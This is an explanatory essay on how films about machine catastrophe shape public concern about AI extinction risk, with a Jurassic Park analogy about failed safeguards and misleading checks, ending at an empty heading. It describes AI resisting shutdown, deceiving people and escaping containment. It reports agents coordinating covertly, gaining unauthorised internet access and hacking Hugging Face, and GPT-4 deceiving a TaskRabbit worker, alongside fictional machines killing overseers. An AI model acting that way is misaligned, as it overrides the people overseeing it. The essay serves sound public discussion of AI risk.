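# AI catastrophe in film and its effect on public concern about AI risk

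## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

For more than half a century, popular films have shown machines killing or enslaving people. In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew. In the backstory of James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel, a military computer system called Skynet becomes sentient and starts a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off. In ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), the Associated Press film writers Jake Coyle and Lindsey Bahr rank *The Terminator* as perhaps the leading screen vision of a world heading toward rule by AI.

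Some people who build AI now describe a real danger in terms close to these plots. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Many readers took Hubinger's statement for a blunder or marketing.

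People on all sides of the AI debate say that films affect how the public hears warnings about AI, but they disagree about how. Films may frighten people about a danger that isn't real, prepare them for one that is, or make a serious warning sound like fiction. The question is whether films about machine catastrophe make people more or less willing to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Answering it requires defining that risk and what counts as taking it seriously.

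### Existential risk and AI takeover

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes from his book *The Precipice*. The term covers risks of human extinction and of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove, even if everyone lived. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

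An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. This need not involve extinction, since people might survive with no say in anything. Extinction could also come without a takeover, for instance if a human group used AI to design a pathogen and lost control of it. Skynet both seizes the weapons and tries to kill everyone, which may be one reason why people confuse takeover with extinction.

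The case for expecting a real system to do this starts from the fact that companies are building AI systems that act towards goals, while nobody has a widely accepted method for making sure that the goals are the right ones. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an agent clever enough to set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve whatever people asked of it. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and influence, since these help with almost any goal. A system that was more capable than its overseers, and whose goals conflicted with theirs, would then have a reason to resist correction and a fair chance of succeeding. On this account, people could die because they were in the way, even if the system did not hate them.

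Faster AI progress could make this worse. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, is about what happens as AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. People would have fewer chances to notice a fault and less of the expertise needed to fix it. A system with the wrong goals might corrupt the next generation or escape the environment its developers meant to keep it in. As a small example of such an escape, Chan and colleagues point to roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues write that loss of control could "potentially"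 lead to catastrophe, including "at the extreme" the marginalization or extinction of humanity. The signatories also allow that AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects this step in Hinton's argument. She told Quanta Magazine that someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not begin by trying to accumulate all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument rests on a false assumption about how intelligence works. The Hugging Face break-in happened a few months later and is only partly relevant to her objection. The agents went far outside their task, which should worry anyone relying on containment, but the episode does not show that they were protecting their own survival.

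Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of this probability, known in the field's slang as "p(doom)". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20 percent, Hinton at between 10 and 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at between 10 and 25 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks that any figure is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

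These numbers should be compared with care, because the speakers are not all estimating the same thing. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's range is for a catastrophic outcome, while Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. A member of the public who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity could likewise mean any of these outcomes, or only that AI will ruin her line of work.

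### Four things that "public concern" can mean

Like "doom", "concern" has several meanings. It can refer to how likely people think the harm is (belief), how much it troubles them (worry), how high they rank it against other problems (priority), or what action they support (support). A pollster could call Joan, a hypothetical 47-year-old pharmacist, and ask her a question about each.

| Meaning | The pollster's question | Joan's answer |
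|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century? | About 10 percent |
| Worry | How much does the possibility trouble you? | Hardly at all; it crosses her mind a few times a year |
| Priority | Where does it come among ten problems for the government? | Ninth, well behind rents and hospital waiting times |
| Support | Should the law require outside safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI system? | Yes |

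Whether Joan seems concerned about AI depends on which of her answers is reported. A newspaper could accurately say that she sees a one-in-ten chance of human extinction, or that she places AI near the bottom of her list of concerns. Her answers are reasonable, since she may have no idea what to feel about a danger of that size, and the ranking makes her weigh AI against worries like paying the rent. She also supports safety tests, but the question mentions no drawbacks. If the pollster added that the tests would delay new medicines, she might well say no. A neighbour who sees no chance of extinction but fears for his job could also say yes to the tests, so support for regulation is poor evidence of belief in existential risk.

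Suppose Joan watches *The Terminator*. Her worry might jump for the evening while her other three answers stay the same. Or she might feel no fear but, on reflection, raise her estimate from 10 percent to 12. Priority is relative, so the priority she gives AI can fall even as her worry about it rises, if a war breaks out and worries her more. A study that finds an effect on one of the four has not shown an effect on the other three. The claim that films "make people concerned about AI" is therefore too vague to test until we specify the kind of concern.

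### The claim in four premises

The usual claim is that the films have made the public take AI catastrophe seriously. Written out, the argument for it needs four premises:

1. Popular films show machine-made catastrophe in a recognisable pattern.
2. The public knows the pattern.
3. Knowing it changes people's belief or worry about real AI.
4. The change makes people treat the risk as a priority.

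The argument holds only if all four premises are true, so small doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together only about a 41 percent chance.

One can check premise 1 by watching the films. It requires many films about dangerous machines, with plots that resemble one another in who builds the machine, why it turns on people and how they fight it, so that a viewer could carry the outline from one film to the next. Premise 2 is about what people know, so it can include people who have never seen *The Terminator* but may still know roughly what Skynet did, from jokes and from the pictures that editors put on news stories.

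Premise 3 will be the hardest to establish because it is a causal claim. If fans of robot films fear AI more than other people do, the films may have frightened them, or people who were already uneasy about machines may have chosen those films. A survey that only compares the two groups can't show which happened. A film could also change some of a viewer's beliefs about AI and not others, for example by persuading her that armies of androids are a real prospect without changing her view of the systems that companies are actually building.

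Premise 4 is the step from thinking a catastrophe possible to ranking it above other things. Joan did not take that step, since she thinks the catastrophe possible but ranks it ninth. The premise is easy to overlook because people usually assume that anyone who believes in a terrible danger wants it dealt with first.

The opposite claim, that the films make people take the risk less seriously, also relies on premises 1 and 2. The difference is that knowing the pattern is supposed to lower belief or worry, perhaps because the real warning sounds like a film plot, and people rank the risk lower as a result. Because both claims share the first two premises, even strong evidence that everybody knows *The Terminator* can't show which one is right.

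### Four rival positions

Ed Finn, the founding director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, holds that fiction inflates fear of the wrong thing. In ASU News' *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute* (2018), he said that science fiction powerfully influences how people think about technology, and that a public always watching for killer robots is not working out which futures it might want. He more or less accepts the first three premises but regrets the result. The Quanta Magazine essay makes a related complaint about the stories people tell about real AI systems. It cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of how OpenAI's GPT-4 model tricked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle for it. Harari left out that the researchers had told the model to hire a human and had given it an account and a false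 name.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons, has the opposite worry, that fiction makes the risk look silly. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She adds that people imagine a scheming machine, whereas actual AI systems have no malevolence. Javorsky does not quite say that the pictures led readers to laugh the subject off, though this position depends on that claim.

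Cameron regards his film as a useful warning. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," he said in CTV News' *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says*, an interview given during the Hollywood strikes of 2023. If nobody listened, the warning failed at premise 3 or premise 4. He expects an arms race in which rival states hand combat to computers, and the fighting moves too fast for any human to step in and calm it down. He puts this danger first, though it is quite different from Skynet's rebellion in the film.

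Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, think that fiction has little effect on most people. In a reply to Finn on the political science site Good Authority, they report a survey experiment on autonomous weapons in which science fiction seemed to affect only its heavy viewers. They do not dispute premises 1 and 2, and they call references to *The Terminator* ubiquitous, but they doubt that premise 3 holds for the general public.

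These positions conflict less than they seem to. Finn could be right about people who love science fiction, and Young and Carpenter about everyone else. Finn and the Future of Life Institute could even both be right about the same viewer, if she became more nervous of humanoid robots and more inclined to smile when a researcher mentioned extinction. The four also discuss different dangers. Finn's remarks concern AI policy in general, Cameron mainly fears weapons, and Young and Carpenter measured opposition to weapons, which is a form of support rather than a belief about extinction. Only the institute's complaint arose from campaigning about AI risk itself.

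## Films in which a machine turns on its makers

In the best-known films about dangerous machines, people put a computer in charge of something vital, it turns on them, and they struggle to switch it off. But the films differ on why the machine turns. Researchers who worry about AI have a fairly specific account of the cause, and a viewer who has learned a different one from films could believe in the danger and still watch for the wrong signs.

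### Malice and indifference

Eden (2016) wrote *The Singularity Controversy* for policy makers who had seen the word "singularity" used in two very different senses. In the scholarly accounts, progress speeds up until it produces minds far more intelligent than ours, after which nobody can foresee how human affairs will go. Scholars disagree about whether those minds will be machines or enhanced people. In what Eden calls the pulp version, humanity fights for survival against an army of hostile robots. He regards this as a variation on the tale of the Golem, the clay servant that escapes its maker's control. Eden complains that critics refute the pulp version and think they have refuted the scholarly one. Some have attributed film plots to researchers who had taken care to reject them.

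Eden dismisses the hostile robots because hatred is an emotion, and nobody has explained why a machine should suddenly acquire emotions that its designers did not give it. Indifference needs no such explanation, and a machine far more intelligent than people might harm them without hating them. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without bearing it any ill will, and they flatten anthills when they build motorways. In Eden's main example, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, well-meaning programmers give a superintelligent system the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, and it begins converting the Earth into paperclip factories. Eden adds a gentler failure, in which the machine means well but does not grasp what people value, and concludes that they would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs.

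Eden draws the line a little too neatly. He himself mentions the argument, which Hinton also makes, that advanced systems would protect themselves. If it is right, a machine with no feelings about people would still fight anyone who tried to switch it off, and its victims might find this hard to tell from hatred. Several of the films are about such a machine.

### Machines that follow their instructions

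In *2001*, the computer HAL runs a ship carrying five astronauts to Jupiter, three of them in hibernation. HAL predicts that part of the ship's antenna will fail, but the crew find nothing wrong with it. The two men who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, and it reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole on a spacewalk, turns off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back aboard, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules. He then learns from a recorded briefing that the voyage was prompted by an alien signal and that only HAL had known this on board.

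Kubrick leaves the audience to connect the secret with the killings. Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the screenplay, explains the connection in his novel of the same year. HAL's makers had built it to be truthful, but the mission's planners later ordered it to deceive the crew, and it broke down under the contradiction. When it learned that the crew might disconnect it, it fought back.

HAL's failure is close to what the researchers fear. The planners gave HAL conflicting instructions without saying which should give way, and it resolved the conflict by killing crew members, which its makers would have rejected at once. They could have prevented the deaths by telling Bowman and Poole the truth, or by keeping the secret from HAL as well. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall the moments when fictional machines make critical decisions. In the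 model's version, HAL is responsible for the mission and the crew's safety but must "above all" keep the crew from learning the objectives. Nobody in the film ranks HAL's duties this way, but the ranking is a fair guess at what went wrong, because killing the crew is one way to keep the objectives from them.

Many viewers will have missed this. An ABC News article describes HAL as "maliciously eliminating the astronauts", although it also notes that much of what HAL is doing stays hidden. *2001* also doesn't show an existential risk, because HAL threatens only one ship and can be stopped by one man with access to the right room.

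In Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a similar fault affects the whole world. The United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer meant to prevent war. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can tamper with it. Soon after it is switched on, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and demands a connection. The two machines develop a language that nobody else can follow. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles, and the governments restore the link too late to save a Soviet town.

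From then on the machines act as one. When Forbin's colleagues try to overload the system, Colossus has the programmers responsible shot. When military technicians try to disarm the missiles one at a time during routine maintenance, it detonates two warheads in their silos. At the end Colossus tells the world that it will bring peace, either with plenty or as "the peace of the unburied dead", and that the choice is up to people. It also predicts that they will come to love it.

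RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* describes machines breaking through their programming as the most familiar trope in films about AI, but the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* never breaks its programming. Its makers asked for an end to war, and it ends war in the most reliable way available, by taking the choice away from people. Eden also warns of this kind of "false utopia", a state that looks desirable while people have irreversibly lost things they need in order to flourish. Although most of humanity is still alive at the end of the film, this is an AI takeover and an existential catastrophe. The obvious precautions were to test the machine before arming it and to keep a way of turning it off, but Forbin, its designer, deliberately left out the off switch as a security measure. The computer in *WarGames* (1983), which cannot tell a game from a nuclear war, is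 a similar case.

*Colossus* illustrates a badly specified goal reasonably well, though not perfectly. The machine makes speeches, and within hours of starting up it is far cleverer than its designers expected. The film's only explanation is that they built it better than they knew.

### Machines at war with humanity

Cameron gives two accounts of why Skynet attacks. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future says that the defence computer came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided their fate in a microsecond. In *Terminator 2*, a company's computers fly unmanned bombers with a perfect record, so Congress funds a system to run strategic defence without human decisions. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its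 enemies at home.

The machines then hunt the survivors, who eventually defeat them, and Skynet sends assassins back in time to prevent that defeat. In the first film, Sarah Connor crushes one of the assassins in a hydraulic press and drives away to prepare for the war. In the second, she and her allies destroy the research that would have led to Skynet, so the war is no longer certain.

Eden treats Skynet as the model of a malevolent machine, one that sends robots to chase crowds and gun them down. He has a point about the robots, but the account of the first strike in Terminator 2 is more plausible than he allows. Skynet attacks because people are about to switch it off, as Hinton's argument would lead one to expect. It is also plausible that Skynet gained control of the weapons after a perfect operational record, since people hand more control to a machine that has always behaved well.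 If its operators had kept the launch decision for themselves, they would have lost only a computer when they panicked and tried to shut it down.

Unlike the researchers, Cameron ties the danger to consciousness. Skynet is safe until it becomes conscious, then immediately turns deadly, and its only stated goal in either film is to survive. The researchers' argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since a system could resist being turned off without feeling anything. Anyone who takes the films as a guide might think that a machine poses no danger while it shows no sign of an inner life.

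Skynet's motive is also easy to get wrong. The language model that Sermanet and colleagues used described Skynet as launching its missiles out of logic, to preserve life on the planet, which is more like the motive of Colossus. They pointed out that in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to its own existence.

*The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, is set long after machines have defeated humanity. Early in the twenty-first century, people created an AI that gave rise to a race of machines, and a war followed. Morpheus, a rebel leader, says nobody knows who struck first, but he knows that people blackened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. The machines responded by growing humans in pods and drawing energy from their bodies, while a simulated world keeps the prisoners' minds occupied. Neo, a young programmer, escapes from the simulation, learns to bend its rules and destroys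 Agent Smith, the program hunting the rebels, but the war is still going on when the film ends.

Eden singles out the power plant as absurd, and he is right about the engineering, since the prisoners have to eat, and burning their food would yield more energy than they do. But the machines' motive fits his argument about indifference well. He points out that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they "seek to enslave" the species, and the machines similarly keep people for their energy. The hatred in the film comes from Smith, who tells Morpheus that humanity is a virus and that he cannot stand the smell. *The Matrix* offers little guidance on prevention, because its account of the war is too vague to show which decision in the twenty-first century was the mistake.

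### Machines that get out

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, who owns a search-engine company, invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to his remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. Ava, who is kept behind glass, causes power cuts that shut off the cameras, and during them she tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory to make way for the next model, so he secretly changes the locks so that the doors will open when the power fails. Nathan then reveals that he was testing whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, which was the one goal he had given her. Ava gets out, and she and another robot stab Nathan to death. She leaves Caleb locked in the house and is last seen at a busy street crossing.

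In *Ex Machina*, Ava openly hates Nathan, and asks him how it feels to have made something that does. Her treatment of Caleb is more disturbing. She has nothing against him, and he has risked a great deal for her, but she leaves him trapped once she no longer needs him. A safety researcher would also recognise the cause of the disaster. Nathan gave a capable system a goal that conflicted with his own and a reason to manipulate people, and he relied on his own vigilance to contain it. He could have let someone else check his precautions, or declined to run the experiment.

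Garland is at least as interested in whether Ava is a person and how that question affects Caleb. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* recounts how Caleb begins to doubt his own humanity, examines his eyeball for digital traces and cuts his skin to make sure he bleeds. A viewer could find the film thought-provoking without becoming particularly worried about AI.

The last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), have the most up-to-date idea of how a machine might gain power. The Entity begins as an American cyberweapon planted on a Russian submarine, where it tricks the crew into firing a torpedo that comes back and sinks them. It spreads through the world's networks, falsifies what people see on screens, and recruits human agents. In the second film it takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another,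 planning to start a war and survive it in a data vault in South Africa. Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise) retrieves the Entity's original source code from the wreck, and his team uses it to lure the Entity into a storage device and trap it.

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning*, governments could act together against the Entity, but for a long time they don't, because each would rather own it than see it destroyed. Ethan is nearly alone in wanting it destroyed. This is a serious point about rivalry between states. The Entity's motive is less convincing, because the films barely explain why it has become sentient and wants to exterminate humanity. They come close to researchers' account of how an AI could escape control, but leave out why it would want to.

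### How common the hostile machine is

Six stories can't establish a pattern, since anyone could choose six others. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* has the broadest sample. It trained a model to read more than 24,000 plot summaries from Wikipedia and judge whether each film had an AI character and whose side it was on. AI appears in nearly 15 percent of this decade's mainstream films. It is a villain about half the time, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. Not every AI villain wants to annihilate humanity, and HAL doesn't, so this share doesn't support the blog's claim that AI on film has roughly a 50 percent chance of seeking our annihilation.

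Films in which the whole of society is in danger are much rarer. Hammele, in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, sorted 71 feature films from 1970 to 2020 into stories of threat, liberation and relationship. In a liberation story, the AI is sympathetic and has to escape from people who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, gives Hammele's counts, though they add up to only 70 films: 29 threat stories, 21 liberation stories and 20 relationship stories. In 14 of the threat stories the AI endangers only individuals, which leaves 15 films, or about one in five, where it endangers society as a whole. The sample covers only Western films and excludes cyborgs and alien robots. The machines relied mainly on toughness and physical strength from the 1970s to the 1990s, and on cunning, manipulation and networks in the 2010s. Ava fits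 the later description, and so does the Entity, which appeared after the sample period.

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) classified the 108 different robots in 134 science fiction films that score above 5 on IMDb. Of the 59 robots that work as servants or assistants, 49 are loyal to their owners and only ten betray them.

The result is narrower than it first seems, however. The loyalty count leaves out the robots that Saffari and colleagues class as soldiers, such as the liquid-metal assassin in *Terminator 2*. Any film with a robot qualified, whatever its subject, so R2-D2 from *Star Wars* counts as much as HAL. The *Terminator* series supplies six of the 108 entries, while Colossus, which has no real body, does not appear at all. Fewer than 6 percent of the films date from before 1980, and about a third date from the five years before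 the study. Saffari and colleagues also regret having almost no films from outside the United States and Western Europe, and in particular no Japanese anime.

Oliveira and Yadollahi studied 34 popular films and franchises with social robots and found that the robots tend to be either extremely sociable or violent and destructive. The sociable ones are slightly more common.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) gives a larger figure for hostile machines. It used software to sort passages from the synopses of 113 films, 565 pages in all, into six groups by vocabulary. The largest group, named "antagonist", accounts for 27 percent of the text that the software could classify, and the next, "support", for 22 percent. These are shares of text, not of films. Typical words in the antagonist group include "grab", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck", and those in the support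 group, which is mostly *Star Wars*, include "ship", "fight" and "battle". The software was good at finding chases and space battles, but it put *2001* and *Colossus* in a small group called "institution", with words such as "president" and "soviet". Two of the films that come nearest to the researchers' argument therefore fall outside the group for dangerous machines.

The most pessimistic figure comes from a benchmark by Sermanet and colleagues, in which human judges approved of only 21.2 percent of the choices made by machines in science fiction. The benchmark draws on 824 works, but the judges labelled answers to just 51 questions, all about critical decisions, when a plot is most likely to go wrong. The collection also counts 95 scientific books as science fiction, including Bostrom's book with the paperclip machine. The 21.2 percent describes turning points in stories, not the share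 of fictional machines that are bad.

Films about AI do not follow a single pattern, and in most of them nobody is trying to end the world. A small number of very famous films do share the story of a machine that revolts against its makers. Spiegel remarks in *Mensch und Maschine* that discussions of the dangers of AI, real or supposed, nearly always echo Skynet or HAL. If he is right, these few films matter far more than their share of the total suggests. The cause of the revolt varies even among them, so counting villains does not capture the difference between HAL and Skynet.

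### Why screenwriters want an enemy

Bostrom's paperclip machine would be hard to film. It has no grudge and nothing to discuss, and if it is as intelligent as Bostrom supposes, it would defeat the people in its way without a fight. The first difficulty is the lack of a visible opponent. Skynet itself never appears on screen in the first two *Terminator* films, and Cameron gives the audience a robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger instead. In *The Matrix*, the Wachowskis put their machines into dark suits and sunglasses. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has a red lens and a gentle voice, which were enough to give the audience an opponent.

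The Entity illustrates the problem with a machine that has no such stand-in, or an inadequate one. The blog Stat Significant complains that the characters spend much of the first hour of *The Final Reckoning* explaining the Entity's plan to one another, and that the Entity has little beyond that plan and lacks the charisma of a villain such as Hans Gruber in *Die Hard*. The filmmakers seem to have anticipated the problem, because they gave the Entity a human accomplice, Gabriel, whom Ethan could fight on the roof of a train and later on a biplane. This is one critic's opinion of one film, but it suggests why a studio might hesitate to make the machine more realistic.

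A film of this kind also needs a fight that people can win, or at least survive. A machine far more capable than humans would have anticipated the hydraulic press that crushes the Terminator. Screenwriters therefore give the machine a weak point that a brave person can reach, such as HAL's memory modules, a research laboratory, or a storage device that somebody has to pull out at the right moment. This makes for a good ending, but it may also leave the impression that such a machine can be beaten after it has taken over. The researchers argue that the time to act is earlier, while people can still correct the system, and that the work consists of testing and arguments about design.

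Films also tend to leave some people alive because the audience needs someone to follow. They therefore tend to show rebels in a ruined world instead of human extinction, though the two outcomes are very different for humanity's long-term prospects.

Some of the malice in these films also comes from using machines to represent people. Hammele finds that the AI almost always stands for something else and that filmmakers almost always humanise it. Students at SWPS University in Warsaw coded 51 films and 22 series for *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023) and likewise recorded humanisation more often than any other theme. They chose popular titles and did not aim for a representative sample. Saffari and colleagues note that some screenwriters use the abuse of robots to talk about racism, xenophobia and class. A robot that stands for a slave or a despised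 worker must be able to suffer and to resent its treatment, so it revolts out of human anger.

*Colossus* relies on these aids less than the other films do. There is no robot army, the machine has no weak point, and the heroes lose. Even so, Sargent left Forbin alive at the end so that someone could look into the camera and refuse.

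## Jurassic Park and the failure of control without malice

In Michael Crichton's *Jurassic Park* (1990), which Steven Spielberg filmed in 1993, the company InGen clones dinosaurs for a theme park on an island off Costa Rica. On the day the first visitors arrive, the animals get loose and start eating people. The computers do what their programmers told them to do and never turn on their makers. The dinosaurs bear no ill will and are dangerous in much the same way as Eden's indifferent machine. This makes the story a natural comparison for people who fear AI without expecting it to hate anyone.

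### How the park fails

InGen's founder, John Hammond, is in a hurry because he has investors to satisfy. Henry Wu, his chief geneticist, wants to replace the animals with slower, more docile ones, but Hammond refuses because he wants real dinosaurs. Hammond has also saved money on a barrier that would protect the dock from storms. In an introduction written as if the events had really happened, Crichton blames the whole industry. He complains that geneticists now work "in secret, and in haste, and for profit", and that there are no detached critics because nearly all of them have a financial stake.

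The collapse begins with Dennis Nedry, who designed the park's computer system. InGen demanded extra work from him, refused to pay for it and hinted to his other clients that he was unreliable. A rival company then hires him to steal dinosaur embryos. To get into the laboratory he switches off the security system, which also cuts the power to the electric fences. He expects to be back at his desk within minutes, but he loses his way in a storm and a dinosaur kills him.

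InGen had several safeguards against an escape. Each depended on an assumption that nobody had properly tested.

| Safeguard | Assumption | What happens in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Electric fences | The power stays on, and animals that have had a shock keep away | Nedry cuts the power, and a tyrannosaur gets out |
| A computer system with no link to the outside | A saboteur would be an outsider | The system's own designer sabotages it |
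| All-female animals | A female dinosaur stays female | Some animals change sex and breed |
| Dependence on lysine, a nutrient that the keepers supply in tablets | Escaped animals could not find enough of it | They eat lysine-rich crops on the mainland |
| A computer count every few minutes | The only possible error is a missing animal | Dozens of young animals go unnoticed |

The breeding is the least foreseeable of these failures. Wu filled gaps in the ancient dinosaur DNA with DNA from living animals, including frogs. Alan Grant, a palaeontologist among the visitors, remembers a study of frogs that can change sex when all their companions are female. Wu checks his records and finds that the breeding species are the ones with frog DNA. He had not known that it would give the dinosaurs this ability.

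The safeguards also depend on the same computer system. Nedry wrote it, and he uses it to disable the fences, door locks and cameras all at once. If each safeguard instead failed independently on one day in a hundred, all three would fail together on only one day in a million. An essay in The New Atlantis for the film's twentieth anniversary remarks that the designers believed they had several layers of protection but had really prepared a chain of failures.

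Spielberg keeps the haste, the sabotage and the frog DNA from the novel, but he softens the story. His Hammond is a kindly old man who survives, whereas in the novel a pack of small scavenging dinosaurs eats him. No dinosaur leaves the island in the film, though some in the novel have reached the mainland before the visitors set out.

### Whether the park had to fail

Ian Malcolm, a mathematician who once consulted for InGen, predicts the disaster before seeing the island. His argument comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Cannon shells fired in almost the same way land close together, but weather systems that begin almost alike soon diverge. Malcolm points out that even a pool ball becomes unpredictable within seconds because of small flaws in the ball and the table. He reasons that a zoo, which also looks simple, will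 behave unpredictably too, so Hammond's park is bound to fail. He is "totally confident" of this and thinks the details don't matter.

The early steps of the argument are mathematically sound. In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially. If the error doubles every day, a mistake of one part in a thousand ruins the forecast after about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten more days, so Hammond could not have solved the problem by hiring better engineers.

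Malcolm's conclusion that the park must fail does not follow from chaos theory. If the park really is unpredictable, he cannot justify total confidence that it will fail. A chaotic system can also vary unpredictably within fixed limits, and Malcolm himself tells his fellow passengers that chaos has an underlying order. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but everyone can be sure that the temperature won't reach 80°C. Whether a raptor can get out depends on the fence, the raptor and the keepers, which are the details Malcolm dismisses. Zoos cannot predict where a tiger will be at noon tomorrow, but they keep it in by watching it and correcting small problems, which doesn't require a long forecast.

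A better argument for eventual failure would be that a small risk accumulates over time. If a park has a 2 percent chance of a serious escape every year, the chance of at least one escape over thirty years is about 45 percent. This argument has little to do with chaos theory, and someone still has to find out whether the yearly risk is 2 percent or 0.002 percent.

Malcolm's biological argument is more useful. He claims that life has always escaped barriers and spread to new territory. Taken literally, this is false, since plenty of species have died out on islands they never left. But he does identify a pressure that works against the keepers. An animal that manages to breed or get through a gap leaves descendants in the new place, however many others fail.

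Malcolm's chaos argument shows only that Hammond's planning cannot rule out failure. With enough at stake, that may be a good reason for precautions, but it gives no reason to think failure is likely. Similarly, the unpredictability of advanced AI systems is a reason to be careful, but it does not support Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent.

### The animal count

Malcolm eventually wins the argument by examining how the park counts its animals. The computer uses video cameras and motion sensors, which cover 92 percent of the island. To make the count faster, the operator enters the number of animals he expects, and the program stops once it has found that many. The staff always enter 238 because they assume there can't be more.

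When Grant finds a piece of raptor eggshell, Malcolm asks the control room to count the animals. The computer finds 238, with every species at its expected number, and Hammond is satisfied. Malcolm then asks it to look for 239, and it finds 239. When he asks for 300, the total climbs through 244, 262 and 283, and the program reports an error because it can find only 292.

| Species | Expected | Found | Surplus |
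|---|---|---|---|
| Velociraptors | 8 | 37 | 29 |
| Procompsognathids ("compys", small scavengers) | 49 | 65 | 16 |
| Othnielia | 16 | 23 | 7 |
| Maiasaurs | 21 | 22 | 1 |
| Hypsilophodontids | 33 | 34 | 1 |
| Ten other species | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| Total | 238 | 292 | 54 |

Crichton's figures add up. The LitCharts study guide to *Jurassic Park* gives the total as 283, but that number comes from partway through the count. Grant's explanation of the surplus is less convincing. He infers two raptor nests, with an average of eight to twelve hatchlings each. Unless the raptors have used a nest more than once, that makes at most 24 young raptors, five fewer than the number on the screen.

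Hammond took the first count as proof that nothing was wrong, but the program would have printed 238 every time, whether or not the animals were breeding. The count could also no longer reliably detect escapes, which was why InGen wanted it. If the program simply counted bodies, as the printouts suggest, 29 of the 37 raptors could leave the island before the number fell below eight and set off an alarm. Shortly afterwards, the visitors saw young raptors on a supply ship heading for the mainland.

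There had been other clues. The island's rat problem had faded away, and nobody asked what was eating the rats. Malcolm had also noticed that a graph of the compys' heights had a single smooth hump. He expected three, because InGen had released the compys in three batches, six months apart. This clue is weaker than he claims, because the humps would merge once the youngest batch had grown up, but it led him to ask for a different count.

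Before trusting a check like this one, people need to ask what it would show if the thing they fear had already happened. A company that tests an AI model for ten kinds of bad behaviour and finds none has learned only about those ten. It also needs an open-ended search for anything odd, preferably by someone who does not share its assumptions. Malcolm used the same equipment as the staff, and he found the surplus animals by having Arnold, the engineer, type in a larger number.

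### The comparison with AI

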